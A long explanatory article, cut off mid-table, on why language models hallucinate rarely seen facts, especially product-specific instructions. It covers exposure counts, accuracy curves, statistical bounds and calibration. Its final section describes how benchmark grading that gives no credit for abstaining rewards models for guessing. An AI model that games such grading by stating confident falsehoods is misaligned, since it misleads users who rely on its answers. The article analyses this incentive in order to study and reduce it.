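# Why language models hallucinate on rare procedural knowledge, and how to detect it

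## What hallucination, rarity and procedure mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT run on such models. Some of what they write is false but just as fluent as what is true, and researchers call these false statements hallucinations. Models hallucinate more often about facts that appeared only a few times in the text they learned from. They may hallucinate most often when giving instructions for a particular product, such as which menu to open, which option to add to a command or how to call a cloud service. This is a hypothesis, and testing it requires some agreement on what a hallucination is, what makes a fact rare and what a procedure is.

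One case comes from Soundslice, a website whose scanner turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Adrian Holovaty (2025), one of its developers, described finding uploaded screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the site's error logs. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a rough way of writing guitar music with keyboard characters. Soundslice could not read ASCII tablature and, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, had never advertised that it could. About five to ten of these images arrived each day for a month or two, according to Holovaty's figures in PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development*. After weeks of puzzlement, he tried ChatGPT himself and got instructions to open a Soundslice account and import the tablature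 there. The company decided to build the importer, which had been near the bottom of its list of software to write that year.

Most of that advice was correct. Soundslice exists, accepts uploads and plays music back. Only one detail about one file format was false, and a guitarist new to the site couldn't have spotted it. The same advice became correct once the importer went live, although nothing in the model had changed. The error rate can't be calculated from this case because the logs recorded only the people who acted on the advice, and nobody has traced what in ChatGPT's training led to the error.

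### How a model comes to state a fact

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm compares these predictions with the actual next token across an enormous body of text. It then adjusts the weights, the numbers that set the strength of the model's internal connections, to make the actual token more probable. After training on enough text about France, the model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". Nobody labels the sentences true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model is trained only on examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall pattern.

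Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides post-training into two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on pairs of instructions and suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model to predict which of several responses people would prefer, then adjust the assistant so that its responses score well with that second model.

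A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights alone. If the Soundslice help pages were in the training text, they changed the weights slightly but did not leave a copy for the model to consult. Those changes may or may not be enough to reproduce a given detail. The alternative is retrieval, in which software fetches documents and gives them to the model before it answers.

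Stating a fact from the weights and reporting a document correctly are different abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested them separately. OpenAI's o3 answered 57% of short factual questions correctly without outside help, but gave acceptable answers to only 36% of requests for a long answer based strictly on a supplied document. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31% and 70%. The two sets of questions differ, so the gap between one model's two scores means little. It is more telling that o3 scored higher than Gemini on the first set and lower on the second.

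### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), but his birthday is in the autumn.

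Other definitions are wider. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also count text that is merely unsupported by evidence. One of their examples is an answer that names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds a date for the manuscript that the reference text does not mention. They acknowledge that the date may be correct. Under the narrower definition, a true statement is never a hallucination, so lucky guesses count as right answers. This makes models that guess a lot look better than they are.

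A reasoning error is a false conclusion drawn from information the model had, and should be treated separately from a missing fact. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model solving 2x + 3 = 11, which correctly reaches 2x = 8, then divides by 2 and gets x = 3. They class this as a hallucination, and Alansari and Luqman do the same with a model that works out 5 + 5 × 5 as 50. That is reasonable in a catalogue of everything that goes wrong, but it doesn't help the study of rare facts, because the question already contained all the information the model needed and there was nothing to look up. It is not always easy to tell the two kinds of error apart. For example, a reply that puts two installation steps in the wrong order might come from a missing fact about the product or from a mistake in working out which step depends on which.

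An answer is unfaithful when it disagrees with a document that the user or the software supplied. In another example from Huang and colleagues, the document places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the mountains. That summary is both unfaithful and false, but an answer can be one without the other. A model that faithfully repeats a manual for last year's version may give a false answer about this year's, and a model that departs from the old manual may happen to be right.

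An abstention is a reply in which the model says it does not know or declines to answer. A model can also stop short of abstaining and give a vague answer. "Sometime in autumn" would have been true of Kalai's birthday, but of little use to anyone who needed the date.

### Accuracy and the hallucination rate

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers incorrectly instead of abstaining.

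| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 75% (3 of 4) | 33% (3 of 9) |
| Model B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 40% | 17% (1 of 6) | 20% (1 of 5) |
| Model C | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 100% (2 of 2) | 20% (2 of 10) |

The hallucination rate describes what a model does when it lacks the right answer. Model A is more accurate than Model B but has a far worse hallucination rate. Model C has the worst hallucination rate possible, yet it gave fewer wrong answers than Model A because it lacked the right answer less often. The last column is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to trust an answer a model has already given.

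Real models differ as widely. OpenAI reports results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate. OpenAI's "error rate" is the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly. The hallucination rate, calculated as the share of questions not answered correctly that the model answered wrongly, is about 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

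*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions, on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses nearly the same measure. A grading model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, "25" is partially correct if the right answer is 24.8. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* as the four counts, accuracy is *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*) and the hallucination rate is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*). In the first results, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%. The instructions told every model that abstaining was better than answering wrongly, a warning that an ordinary user does not give.

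Scores have improved a good deal since then, but different models still lead on the two measures. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The confidence can be a number the model writes in its reply or one a researcher computes from the token probabilities. If a model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, it is well calibrated at that level if about 80 of them are right, and overconfident if only 55 are. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. A model with no information about a person's birthday could give each date a probability of 1 in 365, which would be well calibrated but useless. Calibration alone also does not make a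 model abstain, because something still has to set the confidence level below which it declines to answer.

### What makes a fact rare

A fact's exposure count is the number of times it appeared in a model's training data. The long tail is the very large number of facts that each appeared only a few times. Outsiders can seldom search the training data, so most studies use a popularity proxy, a public number such as page views, in place of the exposure count.

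A fact can be rare even when its subject is famous. JavaScript is one of the most widely used programming languages, but Jackson and colleagues meant their questions to be hard for anyone but an expert, and one they published is about which type of error JavaScript raises when a program applies the delete operator to super.prop. People may also want to know rare facts. Cheng and colleagues built their test of parametric knowledge from questions that reflected wide interest among users, then chose the least frequent topics among them and kept only questions that five strong open models had all failed. One of the remaining questions is about the boiling point of triphosgene. Every answer can be found in Wikipedia, so it was most likely in the models' training data.

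Some facts have an exposure count of zero. These include anything a company changed after the developers collected the training text and, very often, negative facts about products. Before the summer of 2025, for example, hardly anybody had a reason to write that Soundslice does not import ASCII tablature, though that statement would have prevented the Soundslice error.

### Procedures, described and carried out

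A procedure is an ordered set of actions that reaches a stated goal. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued that knowing how to do something cannot consist in knowing that certain things are true. He imagined a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every rule and maxim he can think of. The weak player memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a similar example, in which an instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells a learner that this is a way to swim. The learner now knows that fact but may still drown.

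Ryle's opponents answer that people sometimes learn how to do a thing by reading a manual. They seem to be right about product instructions, at least as far as the reader is concerned. Someone who wants to import a file already knows how to click and type and lacks only the information. Unlike skill at chess, a menu path can be taught in a sentence.

An instruction can work even if its source is unreliable. The encyclopedia describes a case from the philosopher Yuri Cath in which a man learns to change a light bulb from the only accurate entry in a guidebook. The author filled the rest of the book with misleading instructions. Cath thinks the man now knows how to change a bulb. But his success is no reason to trust the book's other pages, and one working procedure from a chatbot is similarly weak evidence that the next will work.

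The instruction "open the File menu and choose Import" implies that the menu exists, that it contains that entry, and that choosing it brings the user closer to the goal. A command itself is neither true nor false, so a described procedure contains a hallucination when the model presents one of these implied claims as fact and the claim is false. Some of these claims follow from general knowledge of the task, while others depend on how the maker happened to design the product.

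Describing a procedure also differs from carrying it out. Agents are models connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that let them act on a computer directly. An agent that types a non-existent option will usually get an error message and can try something else. A person who asks a chatbot for instructions gets all the steps at once and has to discover any wrong one alone, perhaps after completing the earlier ones. An agent's success at a task is therefore weak evidence that the same model would describe the steps correctly without trying them.

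The question about rare procedural knowledge concerns described procedures, especially those that apply to one product in one version. Without the version, there may be no single right answer. For example, the correct answer to whether Soundslice imports ASCII tablature was no in the spring of 2025 and yes after Holovaty's team wrote the importer. Jackson and colleagues required each of their questions to include any version number the answer depended on, but people asking a chatbot for help may leave it out or not know it.

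## How errors rise as facts get rarer

Most of the evidence that models make more errors on rarer facts comes from quiz questions, which are easy to mark, and very little comes from instructions. All of it depends on estimating how often a fact appeared in the training text, which may run to trillions of tokens, and every estimation method misses something.

### Counting exposure

The simplest way to measure how often a subject appears in the training text is to search for its name and count the matches. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) compared such searches with labels that software had added to English Wikipedia, marking mentions of people, places and things, including indirect ones. One passage about the American football player Josh Allen refers to his team as the "Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team". A search for the full name misses the other two, while a search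 for "Buffalo" also returns the city and the animal. Adding known aliases made the results worse, and in the worst case only 27% of the passages returned were about the subject. Searching for facts about software is probably harder still, because thousands of products have a menu called Settings.

Counting names can also overstate how often a fact appears, since a page can mention Dante without giving his birthplace. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, therefore counted the documents that contain both the subject of a question and its answer. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches phrases in a text to encyclopedia entries, on 2.1 terabytes of training text, which took about three weeks, and then on the questions and their accepted answers. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" the linker identified Dante Alighieri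 and Florence, so they counted every document with both as relevant.

This method also makes mistakes. The researchers read one document the method had counted as relevant for each of 300 questions. They found that 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something useful, and the remaining 40% or so only mentioned both names. They also dropped every question with no relevant documents, assuming that the linker had failed, so their results don't cover facts that were missing from the training data.

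A thousand copies of one press release add a thousand to the count, but may teach a model less than a dozen independent accounts would. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if pretraining had presented it in several sentence patterns. Accuracy also depends on the name used in the question. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked about the same facts using different names for the subject, such as David Guetta and his pseudonym Jack Back. When a question used one of the less usual names, accuracy generally rose with both the count for that name and the subject's total count across all its names.

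The usual popularity proxy is Wikipedia page views, which the question set PopQA made standard. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gives some support for it. Across 22 models, page views had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the probability that a model assigned to a subject's name. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.)

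Page views are a much worse guide to exposure within the long tail. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares page views with actual counts from the training data of the OLMo models, which their developers publish in full. For 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, the rank correlation between page views and exposure was 0.76. But the sample consisted of the 200 rarest and 200 most common subjects of each type, and leaving out the middle tends to raise the overall correlation. Among the rarest subjects alone it was 0.10, and among the rarest products 0.27. Any correlation shrinks within a narrow range, but at 0.10 page views are barely useful for ranking rare subjects by exposure.

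Counts from another model's training data may be a better substitute. Kandpal and colleagues ranked quiz questions by number of relevant documents in five large text collections and found nearly the same order in each, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. But most of the questions had between a hundred and a hundred thousand relevant documents, so the agreement may not extend to anything as obscure as a command option.

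### The accuracy curve

Kandpal and colleagues tested two families of open models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, on quiz questions from TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions correctly when the training data held around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it held ten thousand. On average, accuracy rose about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

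Each prompt began with four examples that all gave an answer, so the models had little reason to abstain and nearly every failure was a hallucination. The hallucination rate, which is calculated only over questions the model didn't get right, would therefore be close to 100% at every level of exposure. The curve instead measures how often the model lacked the right answer.

A famous subject did not make up for a rare fact. Across the whole set, accuracy also rose with how often the subject or the answer appeared on its own count. But among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. Gottesman and colleagues found much the same in the small models they trained on Wikipedia, where the number of passages mentioning both subject and answer tracked accuracy better than page views did.

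Some errors are more common when the subject is popular. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted answers from Meta's Llama 3 8B by the page views of their subjects. Correct answers rose from 5% in the least viewed group to 52% in the most viewed. False answers that drew on what the model had learned about the subject also rose, from 1% to 14%. A warning system that looked only for obscure subjects would miss these errors.

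### Whether rarity is the cause

A question about a rare fact might also be vague, difficult, or graded against an answer that nobody had checked properly. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* notes that ordinary tests mix the effects of popularity and difficulty. If these problems fully explained why errors rise as facts get rarer, more exposure to a fact would not improve a model's accuracy on it.

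Kandpal and colleagues used the human answers in Natural Questions to check whether questions about rare facts were vague or carelessly answered. Five people had answered each question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. The researchers marked one person's answer against the other four and found that people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Either problem should have produced more disagreement on those questions. GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern when given the passage containing the answer. So the rare questions were not harder to understand, although these results don't show whether the facts were harder to memorise.

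To test this more directly, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of web text. They grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents C4 contained, picked 100 questions from each group, deleted all the documents relevant to them, and trained a second model on the remainder. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents. On questions that had lost only a few, both models did badly and the deletion made little difference.

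The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. If this made the model slightly worse overall, its accuracy would also fall most where it had been highest, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a drop. The more important limit is that the test only removed documents. It showed that a model can no longer correctly answer questions about common facts when their documents are removed, which is good evidence that exposure matters, but it didn't measure how many extra documents a model would need to learn a rare fact.

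In *Quantifying and Attributing the Hallucination of Large Language Models via Association Analysis*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2023) used regression to try to separate the effect of rarity from that of complexity. They asked five OpenAI models to explain 200 rare terms from Wikipedia, and human annotators checked the explanations. They measured a term's complexity by the length of its article, the number of other terms the article mentioned, and the length of those terms' articles. With complexity held fixed, all five models hallucinated less on the more frequent terms, but the effect was statistically significant only for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. This is weak evidence that rarity itself increases hallucination. All 200 terms were rare, so their frequencies varied little.

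### Errors on facts seen a hundred times

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by writing the training data themselves. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) used Google's Knowledge Graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the subject might be an album, the relation "has track" and the object the name of a song. They turned these triplets into short strings and trained models only on those. To test a model, they gave it a subject and a relation and asked for the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched no object listed for that pair in the training data.

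Every triplet appeared exactly once in each pass through the data, so a fact's exposure count equaled the number of passes. The data had no paraphrases or duplicates to distort that count, and the right answer was always clear. The researchers trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on samples of different sizes. The smallest sample held about 6.5 million triplets and allowed up to 200 passes.

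More passes over the training data reduced errors on that data, and a model needed at least 20 to get close to its lowest error rate. Even after 100 passes, the larger models' hallucination rate stayed above 5% on facts they had been trained on, and the largest model with the longest training got down to about 5%. These models never abstained, so the hallucination rate is the share of all answers that were wrong.

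Part of that remainder came from random sampling. At a temperature of 1.0, a model picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable token, and the rate fell to about 1.5%. However, the models then gave fewer of the valid answers to questions that had several, such as who wrote a paper. On facts that were not in the training data, every model hallucinated at least half the time.

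Unlike the retraining test, these results show the direction of the effect. With the same facts in the same words, more exposure led to fewer errors. The experiment is imperfect because extra passes also meant longer training, and because a model learns less from a hundred identical strings than from a hundred different web pages. The number of competing facts also mattered. A model of the same size hallucinated more when the researchers trained it on ten times as many triplets with the same number of passes.

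They also trained detectors, mostly copies of the same model adapted to label each answer as true or hallucinated. Accuracy is a misleading measure because if only 5% of answers are false, a detector that flags nothing is right 95% of the time. They instead measured precision, the share of flagged answers that are false, and recall, the share of false answers that are flagged. They combined the two into one score across all flagging thresholds. Larger, longer-trained models hallucinated less, but the detectors scored worse on the errors that remained.

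Some of the decline that Hron and colleagues found must come from hallucinations becoming rarer, so the remaining errors may not have been harder to recognise. The paper treats the combined score as independent of how common hallucinations are, but precision depends on it. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If half of all answers are false, about 94% of its alarms are correct. If only 5% are false, its precision falls to about 46%, although it is just as good at telling a false answer from a true one. Whatever the cause of the decline, anyone relying on the alarms will find that a larger share of them are false when errors are rare.

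### How large a model the tail would need

Larger models know more rare facts, so one remedy would be to keep making them larger. Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large they would need to be. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size. Extending that line to human accuracy gave a model with more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM. The estimate varied with the models and questions, and the paper's introduction gives a quadrillion (10^15) parameters as an example of the scale required, but every estimate was far beyond the sizes anyone had tested.

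A newer estimate is much lower. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then used software to check whether the publications existed. As a proxy for exposure they used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Each topic got a quality score between 0 and 1 for how accurate and relevant the references were. The curve they fitted to 16 of the models was

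quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fitted values were α = 1.48 and β = 0.46. Dividing one by the other gives 3.2, so on this curve a tenfold larger model makes up for a topic with about 1,600 times less literature. Size and topic together explained about 60% of the variation in quality.

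The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. According to the curve, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic. This is about 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has, but 1/20,000 of 10^18.

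The 2022 forecast therefore looks far too pessimistic, although the two numbers can't be compared closely because listing references and answering quiz questions are different tasks. It was based on the assumption that future models would differ from BLOOM only in size. Smith and colleagues found quality differences of up to 0.23 between models with the same number of parameters, which suggests that training also matters a good deal. Their own estimate is also an extrapolation, and they did not test procedural knowledge.

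As models get larger, their recall of rare facts seems to improve last. Among the real references that Llama 3.1 produced, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest models repeated what they had seen most often. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to one book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Gottesman and colleagues tested models with at most a billion parameters and found that extra size helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but made little difference for rarer facts.

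### Rare facts in 2026

The strongest recent models know something about most of the obscure facts that researchers have tested them on. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) tested 26 open-weight and 6 proprietary models. To make the questions, the researchers took web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data and looked for pairs that disagreed about a fact. They kept 1,094 questions after a web search and human reviewers had confirmed that both answers had support elsewhere. One question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August, the day of her baptism. The researchers told the models to give every value they recalled and to say they didn't know rather than guess.

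| Model | Gave all documented answers | Gave some | Gave none, or added a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 45% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 2% | 17% | 81% |

The top three models nearly always recalled at least one documented answer, but gave every documented answer only about half the time. An incomplete answer isn't necessarily a hallucination, but a reader who gets one date stated as fact can't tell that the date is disputed. The last column combines wrong answers with abstentions, so it can't be turned into a hallucination rate.

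The low failure rates don't show that models handle rare facts reliably either, because Pan and colleagues defined the tail by a web page's quality score rather than by an exposure count, and it can include well-known subjects such as Mother Teresa. They also counted the documents supporting each answer in a public text collection. Models failed outright less often when more documents supported the more common answer, and gave more complete answers when more documents supported the less common one. Exposure therefore still seems to matter in models that rarely fail outright, though these are correlations and the collection was not the models' own training data.

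Results also varied by field. Averaged over the models, 39% of answers about people, organisations and events were complete. Consumer products and services came last among the fields reported, with 6% complete, 62% partial and 32% failed. One question was about the price of the Freedom 251, a very cheap Indian smartphone that different sources had listed at 4 and 7 US dollars. None of the 32 models gave both prices, and eight either gave neither or added a wrong one. Pan and colleagues suggest that details like prices get less exposure than famous people, but they did not measure exposure separately for each field.

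## Why a model guesses instead of saying it does not know

Rarity helps explain why a model lacks a fact, but the model could still abstain. It often gives a false answer instead, partly for a statistical reason. Under certain assumptions, pretraining on a limited amount of text produces a model that sometimes states falsehoods, even if everything in the text is true. Incentives also matter, because most tests developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining.

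### Facts that nothing else predicts

The statistical argument applies to arbitrary facts, which nothing else in the training data predicts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) give the example that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Someone who hadn't read that sentence could not work out what she ate. By contrast, a model can learn the rule that makes 572 smaller than 120,523 and apply it to new numbers. Menu names and default settings are often arbitrary too, because their makers could have chosen something else.

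Both "sandwich" and "salad" are good predictions after "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna", and a phone keyboard could usefully offer either. But if a model writes whole sentences about what particular people had for lunch, almost all of them will be false, because each person could have eaten many plausible lunches and ate only one.

### Estimating what the data left out

How often such a model errs depends on how many facts its training data left out. Nobody can count those facts directly, but the Good-Turing estimate provides an indirect method. Alan Turing devised it, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

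Suppose a help desk logs ten questions, each about one setting in a program. Five concern the password, three the language, one the time zone and one the font. If we remove one entry at random, there is a 2 in 10 chance that its setting, either the time zone or the font, appears nowhere in the other nine. An eleventh question compares to the first ten in nearly the same way as the removed entry compares to the other nine, so the chance that it concerns a setting not yet in the log is also about 20%. The estimate is therefore the number of items seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

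The algebra gives the same result. If setting *i* comes up with probability pᵢ each time, the chance that *n* observations all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The probability that the next observation is of something new, known as the missing mass, is on average

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The average number of settings seen exactly once is Σ npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing that by *n* gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term, which is almost 1 for anything rare. The method assumes independent observations and constant probabilities. Neither assumption is quite true of web text, because sites copy each other and products change.

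Suppose a model's training data contains 1,000 mentions of product settings, and 200 of these are of settings mentioned only once. The estimated missing mass is 200/1,000, or 20%, so about one in five further mentions would be of a setting absent from the data. The 20% is a share of mentions, not of settings. If the other 800 mentions cover 100 settings, two-thirds of the 300 settings in the data appear only once, but the estimate is still 20%.

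### Why a calibrated model is sometimes wrong

Kalai and Vempala apply calibration to whole statements. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it produces with a given probability appear, on average, with that same probability in the kind of text it learned from. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction.

In the settings example, a calibrated model has to reserve about 20% of its probability for statements that were not in its training data. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. A model that only repeated its training data would avoid these errors, but it would not be calibrated, because it would give too much probability to the statements in that data and none to any others.

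Kalai and Vempala proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

h ≥ m − c − 300F/W − 7/√n

- h is the share of all the model's statements that are false (not the hallucination rate, which leaves out correct answers).
- m is the Good-Turing estimate.
- c is the miscalibration, measured as the share of the model's probability that would have to move between statements to make it calibrated.
- F is the number of true statements of this kind, and W the number of plausible false ones.
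- n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact.

The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

In this setting the model writes without a prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 paper from OpenAI, extended the result to questions and allowed "I don't know" as a valid reply:

h ≥ m − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − d

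- h is now the share of replies that are false when each question comes up as often as it does in the training data.
- n is the number of training examples, each a question with a reply.
- m is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by n. The paper calls this the singleton rate.
- w is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for a birthday.
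- ln is the natural logarithm.
- d is another measure of miscalibration. It compares the model's total probability for all replies it rates above 1/w with how often those replies really occur.

The proof treats the model as a classifier that accepts a reply as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/w. Half the test cases are true replies and half are random wrong ones. If the classifier rejects the 20% of true replies that the training data left out, it misclassifies 10% of all test cases. The model's error rate must be at least about twice the classifier's, or about 20%.

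The correction terms matter a lot in small samples. The table below assumes perfect calibration, 364 wrong answers per question, and a negligible F/W.

| Training mentions | Of settings mentioned once | Minimum error, Kalai and Vempala | Minimum error, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | none | none |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 19% | 8% |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 20% | 19% |

With 1,000 mentions, the last term in Kalai and Vempala's bound is 0.22 and the matching term in OpenAI's is 2.4. Both exceed 0.2, so neither bound guarantees any errors. The 20% in the example is a reasonable estimate, but it isn't a proven minimum.

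The error rate also depends on the number of possible answers. OpenAI's paper describes a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about m − m/(v + 1), where v is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. If every setting in the example had ten possible values, this method would guess one in ten of the missing ones correctly and err about 18% of the time, compared with about 10% if every setting were either on or off.

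Adding abstentions ("I don't know" answers) to the training data does not eliminate guessing. A calibrated model abstains about as often as abstentions appear in the text it learned from, and people who don't know where a setting is rarely publish a page saying so.

### What the bounds leave open

These results bound only an average error rate. A model could memorise all 200 of the settings mentioned once, make errors only on settings it had never seen, and still satisfy the bound. So the theorem does not prove that a model is more likely to get a fact wrong the rarer it is. The evidence for that comes from experiments such as those by Kandpal and colleagues and by Hron and colleagues.

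The bounds also don't explain errors on facts that appear many times. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast country capitals with references to books and articles. Both usually appear repeatedly in training data, so the singleton rate should be low for both, but models rarely get capitals wrong and have often invented references. The paper suggests that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. Missing data doesn't explain the errors that Hron and colleagues found on facts seen a hundred times, either.

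The bounds don't make hallucination inevitable either. OpenAI's paper describes a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated. Post-training can also make a language model less calibrated. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

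### Giving up calibration

Calibration leads to errors, but being uncalibrated is not enough to avoid them. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. They prove that a model with any innovation very probably hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

Suppose there are at most K true statements and U statements that the model has never seen. If all the unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each has at most a K/U chance of being true. With K = 1,000 and U = 1 million, any unseen statement the model might produce has at least a 99.9% chance of being false. Under the same assumptions, there is a 99% chance that at least nine-tenths of the probability the model assigns to unseen statements is on false ones.

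This result makes calibration less central. It also addresses a limitation of one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, which needed fewer assumptions but weakened as the training data grew, leaving open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava ruled this out without adding an assumption, but their bound based on missing mass is weaker by a factor of K + 1. With K = 1,000 and a missing mass of 20%, it guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 0.02%.

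The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is strong. For example, if a company puts the export command under File in every program it makes, a model can correctly guess that a new program has it there too. Das and Srivastava's experiments don't settle how much such patterns matter. The researchers trained very simple models, which predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. Innovation closely tracked what they counted as hallucination, but the judges only decided whether each output could be a review, not whether it was true.

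### Why abstaining loses marks

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it would otherwise guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Right-or-wrong grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which is never less than the score for abstaining. A model that guesses randomly on 1,000 birthdays will get about three right and 997 wrong, and will outscore a model that abstains on all of them.

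Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in OpenAI's 2025 paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so they may unintentionally select for guessing.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, for some t between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability p of being right should answer only if the expected score is above zero:

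p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0. The two pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
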